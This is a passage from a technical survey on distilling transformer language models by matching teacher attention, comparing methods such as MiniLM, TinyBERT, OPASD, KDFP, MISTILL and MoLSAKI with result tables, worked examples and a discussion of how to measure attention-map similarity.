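Jiao and colleagues and the MiniLM team had each found their own method better. To try to settle this, a separate team in Munich compared the main losses in a single code base in *How to Distill your BERT* (Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2023). In their task-agnostic test, six-layer, 768-wide students of BERT-base started from random weights, trained for 100,000 steps and matched only the teacher's last layer. The table shows results for four of the seven GLUE tasks and the average over all seven.

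| Loss | MNLI | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and word prediction | 82.4 | 61.0 | 86.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Hidden states of all tokens | 82.3 | 67.2 | 89.2 | 48.2 | 79.7 |
| Attention scores, squared error | 83.2 | 69.7 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Attention maps, KL divergence | 81.1 | 66.1 | 90.1 | 43.6 | 78.4 |
| Attention maps and value relations | 82.4 | 66.7 | 91.0 | 47.7 | 80.0 |

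Matching attention scores worked best, beating output matching by 2.0 points, but about nine tenths of that lead comes from RTE and MRPC. On the four tasks with the most training data, the average lead is only 0.6 points. Aguilar and colleagues also saw their largest gains from attention matching on RTE and MRPC, so it may help mainly when labelled examples are scarce. However, the Munich scores are the best results from a search over fine-tuning settings, and scores selected this way are less reliable on small test sets.

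The results also include a direct comparison of attention scores and attention maps, which Jiao and colleagues left out. Squared error on scores beat KL divergence on maps by 2.9 points, and half of that difference came from CoLA. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues suggest that squared error matches the teacher more directly and so transfers more of its linguistic knowledge. The students' heads are as wide as the teacher's, so the rank limit that makes scores hard to copy with narrow heads doesn't apply.

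MiniLM's results suggest the opposite, since its KL losses beat TinyBERT's squared error. But MiniLM was trained for up to four times as many steps, on texts up to four times as long. Jiao and colleagues reported that matching scores converges faster, so it may do better in short runs. The TinyBERT students in MiniLM's test were also trained to match attention in every layer, which may have hurt them more than squared error did.

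In their task-specific test, Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues compressed a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base into three layers. Each student started with copies of three teacher layers and then matched the same three layers. Depending on which layers they copied, the averages over seven tasks were:

| Loss | Layers 4, 8, 12 | Layers 1, 8, 12 | Layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and labels | 71.8 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
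| Hidden states of all tokens | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention scores, squared error | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Attention maps, KL divergence | 77.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 |

These averages aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they include CoLA scores near 69 that look like accuracies rather than correlations.

When the small model starts from evenly spaced teacher layers, attention matching leads by about five points. Matching value relations as well as attention maps raises the average to 77.5, the best result for this initialization. Squared error and KL divergence did not differ significantly in paired tests, so the choice of attention loss hardly matters in this setting.

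When the small model starts from the teacher's first three layers, output imitation scores higher than attention transfer, and its 79.4 is the best result in the table. Its score on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, rises from 66.5 to 86.2. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues call attention transfer the best method overall because it does well from every starting point, with scores that vary by about one point, compared with 7.6 for output imitation. They also recommend output imitation from the lower layers as a simpler and faster alternative.

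Much of the five-point lead may therefore come from attention matching repairing a poor initialization. Layer 8 of the teacher was trained on the output of layer 7, but in the evenly spaced student it receives the output of layer 4. Matching the teacher's attention helps the student adapt to this mismatch. A student initialized with the teacher's embeddings and first three layers doesn't have this mismatch. It already produces the teacher's attention in those layers, so the attention loss starts near zero and gives almost no gradient.

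The 79.4 is therefore an incomplete test of attention matching, because the models it was compared with had targets only from the teacher's bottom layers, a mapping that also worked poorly for TinyBERT. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues did not try copying the first three layers while matching attention in higher layers.

Starting weights mattered much less in the longer task-agnostic runs. Copying the teacher's first six layers instead of starting from random weights raised the output student's average from 79.3 to 79.6 and lowered the attention-score student's from 81.3 to 80.8. Sanh and colleagues found a much larger benefit with DistilBERT. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues suggest the benefit shrinks when distillation continues for long enough.

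Their training took 58 hours on one A100 processor, compared with 720 hours for DistilBERT on the older V100, which is about half as fast. They used short texts and an optimised training system for both the attention-matching student and the output-matching student. The output-matching student also beat DistilBERT's published average, by 79.3 to 78.5, so attention matching is not the main reason for the saving.

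### Hidden states as a rival target

Udagawa and colleagues compared MiniLMv2 with training students to imitate the teacher's hidden states and outputs, using four student sizes. Their English students learned from BERT-base and their multilingual students from a version of XLM-R. The table shows average scores on English GLUE, excluding CoLA, and average accuracy across XNLI's 15 languages. Each score comes from the best of several layer mappings.

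| Student | GLUE, outputs | GLUE, hidden states | GLUE, MiniLMv2 | XNLI, outputs | XNLI, hidden states | XNLI, MiniLMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, width 768 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
| 6 layers, width 384 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 67.5 |
| 4 layers, width 576 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| 3 layers, width 384 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

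MiniLMv2 beats hidden-state matching by 2.1 to 4.8 points on XNLI. On English GLUE, it clearly leads at only one student size, and the three-layer student does better with hidden-state matching. The other GLUE differences are at most 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. Udagawa and colleagues tried five layer mappings for hidden-state matching and three for MiniLMv2, which gives hidden-state matching a slight advantage when the best results are compared.

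Udagawa and colleagues began the output students as hidden-state students, because output imitation converges slowly from scratch. The output students are therefore not a clean baseline. The results show that a further phase of output imitation adds little on most tasks and can do harm, especially to the smallest multilingual student.

Leaving out CoLA also makes output imitation look worse. With CoLA included, the English students trained to imitate outputs average 79.9, 75.3 and 74.0 at the three larger sizes, compared with 79.4, 74.4 and 73.9 for those trained to imitate hidden states. MiniLMv2 still leads at these sizes, with 80.5, 76.7 and 74.5.

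DirectMiniLM gives a better test of whether attention vectors are better targets than hidden states, because its loss differs from the hidden-state loss only in which vectors it matches. On English GLUE without CoLA, it scores 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than hidden-state matching for the two six-layer students, and 0.2 and 0.6 points lower for the two smaller students. On XNLI, it scores 1.1 to 3.4 points higher at three student sizes and 0.1 points lower at the largest. Queries, keys and values are often better targets than hidden states, but the advantage depends on the student's size and the task.

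### When attention losses hurt

Attention matching did worse in a test on embedding models, which turn each text into a vector so that a search system can compare queries with documents. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) compressed an embedding model from 109 million parameters to 23 million. They trained the student to minimize the distance between its output vector and the teacher's. A search system can then encode its documents once with the teacher and its queries with the smaller student.

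They also tried adding the internal losses of three older methods to their own. After one pass through the training data, the scores on a small search benchmark (a measure of how highly the system ranks relevant documents) were:

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| Output vectors only | 60.7 |
| With DistilBERT's hidden-state loss | 55.3 |
| With MiniLM's losses | 54.9 |
| With TinyBERT's attention and hidden-state losses | 53.7 |

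Vujanic and Rückstieß call this result counterintuitive because the added losses give the student more information about the teacher. The added losses did not stop the student from matching the teacher's output vectors, since the distance between the two on held-out text was nearly the same for each of the four losses.

One possible cause of the drop is that the losses conflicted with what the student had already learned. The student started from MiniLM-L6-v2, whose heads had their own functions, and the MiniLM and TinyBERT losses matched those heads by position to the heads of an unrelated teacher. Jiao and colleagues saw a smaller drop when they applied TinyBERT's losses to a normally pretrained BERT. But mismatched heads can't be the whole explanation, because DistilBERT's loss compares only hidden states and still lowered the score by 5.4 points.

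Chance may also have affected the result. The comparison uses one benchmark and one training pass, while the full method trains for 30 passes. In another experiment, Vujanic and Rückstieß discarded results from the first pass of each training cycle because search performance varied so much at high learning rates.

Output matching alone worked well. After full training, the student averaged 53.9 on 14 search datasets, compared with 56.1 for its teacher. A model of the same size that had no teacher, but used the teacher's training data and procedure, averaged 50.9. A student can therefore improve a great deal without further attention matching. However, this student's starting weights came from MiniLM, which was trained with attention matching, so the results don't show that the earlier attention matching was unnecessary.

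### The gap on CoLA

Students that imitate attention tend to fall furthest behind on CoLA. MiniLMv2's six-layer student trails BERT-base by 6.4 points there, and TinyBERT trails by 16.1. On the GLUE test sets, the MiniLMv2 student scores 46.6 on CoLA, compared with 52.1 for BERT-base, and is at most 1.5 points behind on every other task.

CoLA's scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. Most of the other tasks use accuracy, but CoLA uses a correlation, which changes faster. On a test with 700 grammatical and 300 ungrammatical sentences, a model that accepts 650 of the grammatical ones and rejects 190 of the ungrammatical ones has an accuracy of 84% and a correlation of 0.60. If it accepts 640 and rejects 140, its accuracy falls 6 points to 78%, but its correlation falls to 0.44, a drop of nearly 17 points on a 100-point scale. Even after adjusting for this, TinyBERT's deficit would still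 be larger on CoLA than on any other task, but CoLA counts for too much in the averages.

When Wang and colleagues compared MiniLMv2 with MobileBERT, their student of the same size scored higher on most tasks but lower on CoLA, a test of grammar judgment (44.9 compared with 51.1). They argue that judging grammar requires fine-grained linguistic knowledge that models get from predicting words, which is part of MobileBERT's training but not MiniLMv2's. In preliminary experiments, further training on word prediction improved CoLA but slightly lowered the other GLUE scores, though they give no figures.

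Other comparisons partly support this explanation. The small BERT, trained only to predict words, beats all three attention-matching students of its size on CoLA. In tests by Udagawa and colleagues, adding output imitation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's word predictions, raised the largest English student's CoLA score from 45.9 to 50.8, while its average on the other tasks stayed at 84.1.

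A student can still score well on CoLA without training on word prediction. Udagawa and colleagues' MiniLMv2 student reached 53.1 this way, higher than the student that learned from outputs. In the Munich study, the student that matched attention scores reached 53.5, close to the 54.4 of the student that learned from outputs and word prediction. The student that matched attention maps with KL divergence scored only 43.6, so the form of the attention loss can matter as much as whether the student trains on word prediction.

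The student's capacity matters too. Halving the width of MiniLMv2's six-layer student of BERT-base lowers its CoLA score by 10.7 points and its average on the other seven tasks by only 1.8. Better teachers don't close the gap on CoLA, where the narrow students of BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large score 41.8, 41.6 and 42.6, even though the RoBERTa-large student does better than the other two on most other tasks.

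A MiniLMv2 student with 12 layers and the full width of 768, distilled from BERT-large, scored 62.3 on CoLA, higher than BERT-base's 58.9. Wang and colleagues came close to BERT-base with a narrower MiniLM student, which had 12 layers and a width of 384 and scored 58.5. They used a stronger teacher, 160 gigabytes of text and batches eight times as large as those for their other narrow students, which learned from BERT-base. Neither student learned to predict words during distillation, so a larger model or more extensive training can apparently make up for that.

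## Students that start with trained attention heads

MiniLM's students start from random weights, so training can give each head whatever role lowers the loss. In a student that is already trained, the heads have roles before distillation begins. These are the same as the teacher's, and in the same order, if the student began as a copy of the teacher, but both the roles and their order may differ if the two models were trained separately.

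Suppose a teacher's first head puts 0.9 of each token's attention on the token itself and 0.1 on the previous token, and its second head does the reverse. The student has learned the same two heads in the opposite order, with its output projection arranged to match. The two layers compute the same function, but a loss that pairs heads by position gives a KL divergence of 1.76 for each head. Reducing this loss makes the student's heads swap attention patterns but not values or output projections, which damages a layer that already matched the teacher's.

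Averaging each model's heads before comparing them avoids the conflict. In this example, each model's average is 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the order of its heads, so the loss is zero. Nearly all recent methods for trained students pool attention in a similar way, even when the student has the teacher's own heads.

### Heads inherited from the teacher

A student made by removing layers from its teacher keeps the teacher's heads in order, but many of its layers no longer get the inputs they trained on. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, found that a short training run didn't repair this. They cut layers from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia and trained what was left on 100 million tokens. On HellaSwag, where a model picks one of four continuations of a text, the cut model scored 26.2% before training and 30.2% after ordinary training. After distillation it scored 25.9%, about the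 same as guessing. A separately pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 41.6% with no further training.

Their distillation losses did not include attention maps, so the experiment provides little evidence about attention matching. But it shows that inherited heads help little when training is too short to reconnect them. DistilBERT and its successors had far longer training runs relative to their size.

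In the simplest case, the student starts as a complete copy of its teacher. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* uses one language model in both roles. The student generates reasoning for a mathematics problem. The teacher, frozen at the initial weights, receives the same reasoning along with a verified solution. Output distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The paper's method, OPASD, adds a loss on attention in the last layer, averaged over heads.

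Heads, layers and tokenizer all agree here, so the only mismatch is in the text. The teacher can attend to the solution, which the student can't see. OPASD drops those positions and rescales the rest. If $V$ is the set of positions that the student can see and $a_i$ is the weight on position $i$, the target is

$$\tilde{a}_i^{\mathrm{tea}} = \frac{a_i^{\mathrm{tea}}}{\sum_{j \in V} a_j^{\mathrm{tea}}}$$

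Suppose the teacher puts 0.80 of its attention on the solution, 0.15 on a condition in the problem and 0.05 on an earlier step. The target is then 0.75 on the condition and 0.25 on the step, which keeps their three-to-one ratio. The target still depends on the solution, because the teacher computes its queries and keys for the reasoning from hidden states that already contain information from it.

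But OPASD averages the heads before it rescales, which reduces the influence of the heads that attend to the solution most. For example, a teacher might have one head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the solution and 0.1 on step A, and another that puts all of its attention on step B. Averaging the heads, then excluding the solution and rescaling, gives step A 0.09 and step B 0.91. Rescaling each head before averaging would give each step 0.5.

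The attention loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average $m$ of the two:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\tilde{a}^{\mathrm{tea}} \,\|\, m\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(a^{\mathrm{stu}} \,\|\, m\right)$$

The total loss is the output loss plus half the attention loss. The models are three sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family of language models. The scores are average accuracies on four sets of competition problems.

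| Model | Before training | Output loss only | Output and attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.75 | 29.04 | 34.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.80 | 42.36 | 50.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.57 | 49.45 | 55.42 |

The attention loss adds 5.0 to 8.4 points. The largest gain is on the 4B model, partly because the baseline ended up scoring below the untrained model. The baseline's answers grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens during training as it went back over its steps more often, while answers with the attention loss stayed under about 1,600. Some of the baseline's longer answers may have been cut off by the test's length limit, since raising that limit from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens reduced the gap from 8.4 to 5.8 points.

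The two training runs also clipped large output losses in different ways. A control run on the 1.7B model with matched clipping scored 29.09 without the attention loss, so clipping doesn't seem to explain the gain. However, the control's score of 29.56 on AIME 2025, one of the four sets, isn't possible with twelve attempts at each of the 30 problems, because scores would then move in steps of 0.28 points. The control may have used a different scoring procedure from the main runs.

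It is less clear that the gain comes from learning the attention of a teacher that is given the solution. On the 4B model, the divergence between student and teacher attention averaged 0.0055 over the first 20 training steps and 0.0029 over the last 20. The largest possible value is 0.693, so the two had nearly the same attention from the start. That could happen if most last-layer heads attend mainly to the first token, as heads in many language models do. Since the teacher is the starting model, the attention loss may therefore help largely by keeping the student's attention near its starting point. None of the reported ablations tests this by keeping the attention loss while hiding the solution from the teacher that supplies the attention target.

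An ablation on the 1.7B model fits this explanation. The normal method drops the attention that went to the solution, but one variant moved it to random positions in the problem. This variant scored 32.15, 1.9 points below the normal method and 3.1 above training with no attention loss, so a partly random target kept more than half of the gain. Another variant distributed the same attention across the problem in proportion to the teacher's own weights and scored slightly lower, at 31.39.

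Matching more layers didn't help either. Matching the last two lowered the 1.7B model's score from 34.02 to 32.54, and matching the last three lowered it to 31.04. MiniLM's students also did best when matching only the last layer, though they started from random weights.

### Matching what the heads produce together

Swift and Psounis choose not to match heads when the student was trained separately from the teacher. They argue that heads specialise during training without outside control, so there is no guarantee that a teacher's head and the student's head in the same position have comparable functions. They suggest that interpretability tools might one day identify which heads correspond.

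Their method, KDFP, instead matches the output of each layer's whole attention block. That output is the sum $\sum_i A_iV_iW_i^O$, so the order of the heads doesn't matter, and it reflects what they move as well as where they look. For a student layer $m$ and its teacher layer $g(m)$, the attention part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(O_m^{\mathrm{stu}}P,\; O_{g(m)}^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

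where $O$ is the block's output and $P$ is a learned matrix that converts the student's width to the teacher's. The student layers imitate evenly spaced teacher layers, and all of them share one $P$. Five more terms have the same weight as this one. They cover the embeddings, the feed-forward outputs, the hidden states, the teacher's output probabilities and ordinary next-token prediction. The output term needs a shared vocabulary, which the Pythia models have.

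Swift and Psounis distilled Pythia-2.8B into the pretrained 1.4B model, again on 100 million tokens, or about 0.03% of what the student had seen in pretraining. Averages over nine benchmarks were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 42.36 |
| Next-token prediction only | 42.27 |
| With the teacher's outputs | 42.32 |
| With outputs and hidden states | 42.91 |
| KDFP | 43.58 |

KDFP's lead over the version with hidden states can't be credited to attention, because KDFP also adds the feed-forward outputs and the embeddings and measures the output loss differently. Swift and Psounis ran a better test on HellaSwag by removing one loss term at a time. The student trained with all the terms scored 41.60%. Without the attention outputs it scored 41.45%, or about 15 fewer correct answers per 10,000 questions, and without the feed-forward outputs it scored 40.40%. None of these students beat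 the 41.64% that the model scored before any distillation.

They also tried adding a single internal target to the output losses, with a fixed random matrix in place of the learned $P$. Attention outputs, feed-forward outputs, hidden states and embeddings all gave exactly 41.42%, which suggests that the added terms had almost no effect on the student. KDFP avoids the problem of head order, but there is no good evidence that its attention term improves the student.

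### Ranking heads by their effect

MISTILL, the method in *Characterize Then Distill*, uses the attention of individual heads in separately trained models. It first identifies which heads matter. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary, reasons in text and writes diagnosis codes such as N18.9. Because it writes codes one character at a time, it makes each choice at a single token. If its reasoning has already mentioned the similar code N18.1, it chooses between the two when it writes the final 9. The paper calls this a contrastive decision.

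The strength of a choice is its margin, the logit of the chosen token minus the combined logit of its competitors. To measure a head's importance, the method replaces the head's output with its average over the document and records how far the margin falls:

$$I_h = \mathrm{margin} - \mathrm{margin}_{\,h\ \mathrm{replaced}}$$

It then subtracts the same quantity measured at points where the model isn't choosing a code, which discounts heads that matter everywhere. Replacing the eight top-ranked heads of the teacher's 1,600 removes 62% of the margin for a code's first letter, while replacing eight random heads removes almost none. Measuring every head exactly at every token would take too much computation, so the rankings for later characters and contrastive decisions use a gradient-based estimate.

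Each model then pools the attention of its own 40 top-ranked heads. No student head needs a partner in the teacher. Let $a_{h,q,j}$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from position $q$ to token $j$, and let $w_h$ be a weight that grows with the head's importance. The pooled attention on a stretch of text $b$ is

$$\bar{a}_{q,b} = \sum_h w_h \sum_{j \in b} a_{h,q,j}$$

The stretches are lines in the list of candidate codes, 32-word windows of the discharge summary and sentences of the reasoning. They don't depend on the tokenizer, so if the teacher splits a line into ten tokens and the student splits it into seven, each model still has one number for that line. Tokenizer differences remain a problem at the positions where attention starts. The student SmolLM3-3B merges runs of digits into single tokens, so some of the teacher's choices have no separate token in the student. For that student,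 the loss covers 73% of the contrastive decisions and 53% of the other choices after the first letter.

At each position the attention loss is

$$\ell_q = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar{a}_q^{\mathrm{tea}} \,\|\, \bar{a}_q^{\mathrm{stu}}\right) + \left(m_q^{\mathrm{stu}}c_q^{\mathrm{stu}} - m_q^{\mathrm{tea}}c_q^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)^2$$

Here $m_q$ is the pooled attention on the text most relevant to the choice, such as the chosen code's line in the list, and $c_q$ is the share of the margin that the pooled heads contribute directly. The squared term accounts for information that attention maps lack, since a student whose heads attend to the right line but pass on nothing useful would have a low $c_q$. A further penalty on $c_q$ alone harmed students in a pilot, and the final method omits it.

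This loss is added to ordinary training on the teacher's written reasoning and output probabilities, over 493 discharge summaries. The students are SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, which shares the teacher's tokenizer. They are evaluated on F1 over the predicted codes and on recovery, which measures how much of a contrastive decision the student's own top 40 heads carry. Recovery is computed by copying those heads' outputs from one patient's summary into another, where the model would write a different code, and recording the share of the original decision that this restores.

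| Student | Training | F1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 0.003 | 0.416 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Text and outputs | 0.055 | 0.476 |
| SmolLM3-3B | With attention loss | 0.046 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.104 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-4B | Text and outputs | 0.143 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-4B | With attention loss | 0.149 | 0.872 |

The attention loss makes no detectable difference to the task score. Rounding affects the score much more. All the students in the table trained with 16-bit weights, which can round away small updates. Without the attention loss, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights raised Qwen3-4B's F1 from 0.143 to 0.187. With both the 32-bit copy and the attention loss, F1 reached 0.176 after a new search for the loss weight.

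Recovery rises with the attention loss, by a lot in SmolLM3-3B. However, that student usually fails to complete the task. Only 29% of its answers were readable lists of codes after training with the attention loss, and 38% without it. Its recovery was measured by giving it the teacher's reasoning instead of its own, although the advantage also appeared on the minority of texts where it finished its own reasoning. In Qwen3-4B the gain is small and limited to contrastive decisions. For other choices after the first letter, recovery was slightly lower with the attention loss.

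The gain depends on applying the loss at the teacher's decision points. When the loss supervised the top heads at random positions, recovery fell below that of the untrained student in both models, to 0.304 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.631 in Qwen3-4B. Putting extra weight on the ordinary token loss at the decision points did not help Qwen3-4B. The gain also depends on ranking the teacher's heads, at least for SmolLM3-3B, where targets from unranked heads gave recoveries of only 0.407 to 0.464.

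The evidence is weaker outside clinical coding. In separate trials that trained students to answer multi-step questions and write programs, the attention loss did not detectably improve recovery over ordinary distillation.

### Attention to key words, step by step

*Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* introduces MoLSAKI, which selects words rather than ranking heads as MISTILL does. The method is based on the observation that language models attend more to numbers than to other words when they solve arithmetic problems, and that the numbers they attend to change from step to step.

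The method splits a question and its written solution into steps at the full stops and marks the key words, which are numbers in mathematics and selected keywords in common-sense questions. For each layer $l$ it adds up the attention from all tokens in step $k$ to all tokens in key word $p$:

$$B_l[k,p] = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{step}\ k}\;\sum_{j \in \mathrm{word}\ p} A_l[i,j]$$

Each layer contributes a single attention matrix $A_l$, so the loss doesn't distinguish between heads. A problem with five steps and 13 numbers gives a 5 by 13 table in both models, even if their tokenizers differ.

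MoLSAKI then combines the layers, giving a teacher layer more weight the more its attention varies between neighbouring key words. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, nearly all the weight goes to layers 13 to 15. A small trainable module computes the student's layer weights from the student's value vectors. The attention loss applies a softmax to each row of the teacher's and student's combined tables and takes the KL divergence between the results.

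Summing makes the tables the same size, but their values are still on different scales. Suppose every token in a step gives 0.15 of its attention to one number and 0.05 to another. If the teacher's tokenizer cuts the step into 20 tokens, the sums are 3 and 1, and the softmax turns them into 0.88 and 0.12. If the student's tokenizer cuts it into 10, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, which become 0.73 and 0.27. The loss then penalises the student even though its attention per token is identical to the teacher's. Dividing each row by its total, as OPASD does, would give 0.75 and 0.25 in both models.

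The baseline here trains the student to give the answer and to write the teacher's reasoning, and MoLSAKI adds the attention loss to the same training. The students are GPT-2 Large, whose teacher is Llama3-8B, and TinyLlama-1.1B, whose teacher is Qwen2.5-32B. Both students trained on SVAMP for the four arithmetic tests and on CommonsenseQA for the last column.

| Student | Attention loss | SVAMP | SingleEq | AsDiv | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
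|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No | 48.0 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Yes | 49.5 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 15.1 | 21.0 |
| TinyLlama | No | 59.5 | 48.1 | 33.5 | 13.8 | 28.9 |
| TinyLlama | Yes | 68.5 | 51.8 | 43.3 | 16.9 | 30.3 |

All ten scores rise, by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-2 Large and 5.4 for TinyLlama. The arithmetic gains are more convincing because they carry over to three tests that the students didn't train on. GPT-2 Large's result on CommonsenseQA means little, because guessing among the five answers would score 20%.

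How MoLSAKI combines layers seems to matter less than having an attention loss. With the smaller GPT-2 Medium as the student, the average on SVAMP and AsDiv was 29.2 without the attention loss. Matching only the last layer of each model raised it to 35.6, and the full mixture raised it to 37.5. Nine other pairs of single layers also beat the result without the attention loss, by 1.4 to 6.4 points. The groups of layers in *CompoDistill* had a similar advantage over single pairs.

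The attention targets don't have to come from the model that wrote the solutions. In one experiment, Google's PaLM-540B wrote the solutions and Llama3-8B supplied the attention targets. The attention loss still raised GPT-2 Large's average on three arithmetic tests from 36.4 to 39.3, so the gain can't depend on copying how PaLM arrived at its solutions. A simpler explanation is that the loss shows the student which numbers each sentence uses. If so, labels from a simple program that links each sentence to the numbers it mentions might work nearly as well.

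### What remains of attention structure after pooling

The four methods discard different parts of the teacher's attention:

| Method | Heads | Layers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPASD | Average of all heads | Last layer only | Every token the student can see |
| KDFP | Sum of the heads' outputs | Evenly spaced pairs | Every token |
| MISTILL | Weighted average of 40 heads | Mixed, wherever the heads are | Lines, windows and sentences |
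| MoLSAKI | Not distinguished | Weighted sum of all layers | Steps and key words |

Pooling makes the target much smaller. MISTILL's training prompts are about 30,000 tokens long, so at a single position the teacher's 40 heads produce about 1.2 million attention weights. The loss reduces these to one share of attention for each stretch of text, and more than 1,000 of the stretches come from the list of candidate codes. In MoLSAKI's example, pooling reduces the attention of an entire model to 65 numbers.

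A pooled target can show that a step in the reasoning depends on a certain line or number, but not which heads or layers attend to it. As with averaged maps, a student can match the target even if its heads are arranged quite differently from the teacher's.

MISTILL's controls suggest that students keep relying on the heads they already used. In one control, the attention loss supervised the 40 heads in SmolLM3-3B that most opposed the right decision, instead of the 40 that most supported it. Recovery was 0.841 and 0.835 in two runs, at least as high as the 0.789 and 0.774 from supervising the supporting heads. After training, the student's most important heads were largely the same as before, and at most one of them had been supervised. The loss changed what the important heads did without acting on them directly, presumably through the layers they share with the rest of the model.

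Changing where the student's heads attend can also have little effect on its decisions. On two sets of medical texts in which human coders had marked the evidence for each code, the top heads of MISTILL's students attended more to that evidence than those of ordinarily distilled students. Supervising random student heads instead increased attention to the evidence by about as much. Deleting the evidence weakened the decisions of MISTILL's students only slightly more than those of the others. The difference was 1.4% of the margin on one set and 0.3% on the other, and the smaller difference could easily be chance.

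## Whether students reproduce the teacher's attention patterns and functions

Benchmark scores can show that imitating attention helps a student, but not whether the student's heads attend like the teacher's. No published study seems to compare the attention maps or head roles of trained TinyBERT, MiniLM or MiniLMv2 students with those of their teachers.

Work on image models comes a little closer to answering this question. *Attention Distillation* (2022) reports the KL divergence between teacher and student attention maps for a few example images, but only after combining each model's heads into one map. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) trained a small model to match its teacher's last-layer attention, then measured how far and how narrowly the student's heads attended. The student's last layer developed a mix of local and wide-ranging heads, and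 several layers below it changed too. These measurements don't establish that the student attends to the same parts of an image as its teacher, because two heads can match on both measures and still attend to quite different parts.

### Measuring similarity between maps

Researchers mostly use three measures. KL divergence compares two maps row by row. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of weights:

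$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's average weight.

All three need a baseline, because heads with different jobs can have similar maps. Suppose two heads both put 0.8 of a token's attention on the first token of the text. One puts 0.19 on the previous token and 0.01 on the current token, and the other swaps these two weights. For that row, their cosine similarity is 0.95, as is their correlation if the text has 100 tokens. If the first token is excluded, the cosine similarity falls to about 0.1.

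In models that generate text, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so nearly half of every attention map is zero. These shared zeros can raise the correlation between two maps even when their permitted weights are unrelated. For example, if the unrelated weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the correlation is 0 over the permitted weights but about 0.33 over the whole map. The cosine similarity is about 0.5 in both cases.

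Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, show how high a baseline can be. They paired each head and feed-forward layer of a teacher with the most similar one in a student and calculated

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M}\mathrm{sim}(t,s)\,\bigl(1-|I_t-I_s|\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the set of pairs, sim compares the components' activations rather than their attention maps, and $I$ is a component's importance to the task on a scale from 0 to 1. On continuing a number sequence, BERT and its student DistilBERT scored 0.887. GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, scored 0.765 with DistilBERT, which never learned from it.

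High alignment doesn't guarantee that the student can do the task either. GPT-2 and its student, DistilGPT-2, had an alignment score of 0.918 on a task that the student usually gets wrong. One reason may be that most components matter little in either model. For example, a pair with importances of 0.02 and 0.05 has a second factor of 0.97, whatever the components do.

### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of attention maps, using GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT-2 as the student. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and DistilGPT-2 has six layers of the same width. DistilGPT-2 started with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, then learned to match GPT-2's output probabilities and to predict the next word. Its training had no attention loss, so it is a baseline for attention matching rather than a test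 of it.

Studies of GPT-2 number layers and heads from 0, so L9H1 is head 1 in the tenth layer. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran the teacher and the student on 1,000 short stories and compared attention maps in paired layers. Proportional mapping spreads the student's six layers over the teacher's full depth, while same-index mapping pairs layers with the same number.

| Layer mapping | Mean cosine similarity | Range |
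|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.894 | 0.610 to 0.993 |
| Same-index | 0.631 | 0.038 to 0.981 |

The same-index figure is a rough baseline for heads that don't correspond. Proportional mapping closes about 71% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect match. A proper baseline would be lower, because both mappings pair the two models' first layers, which are nearly identical.

The study also looked at circuits, which are small sets of heads and feed-forward layers that together perform a task. Researchers often test a circuit with activation patching. They run a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then insert one head's output from the normal run into the corrupted run. If $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, the head's effect is

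$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{m_{\mathrm{normal}} - m_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 1 means this output alone fully restores the answer. Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection between components.

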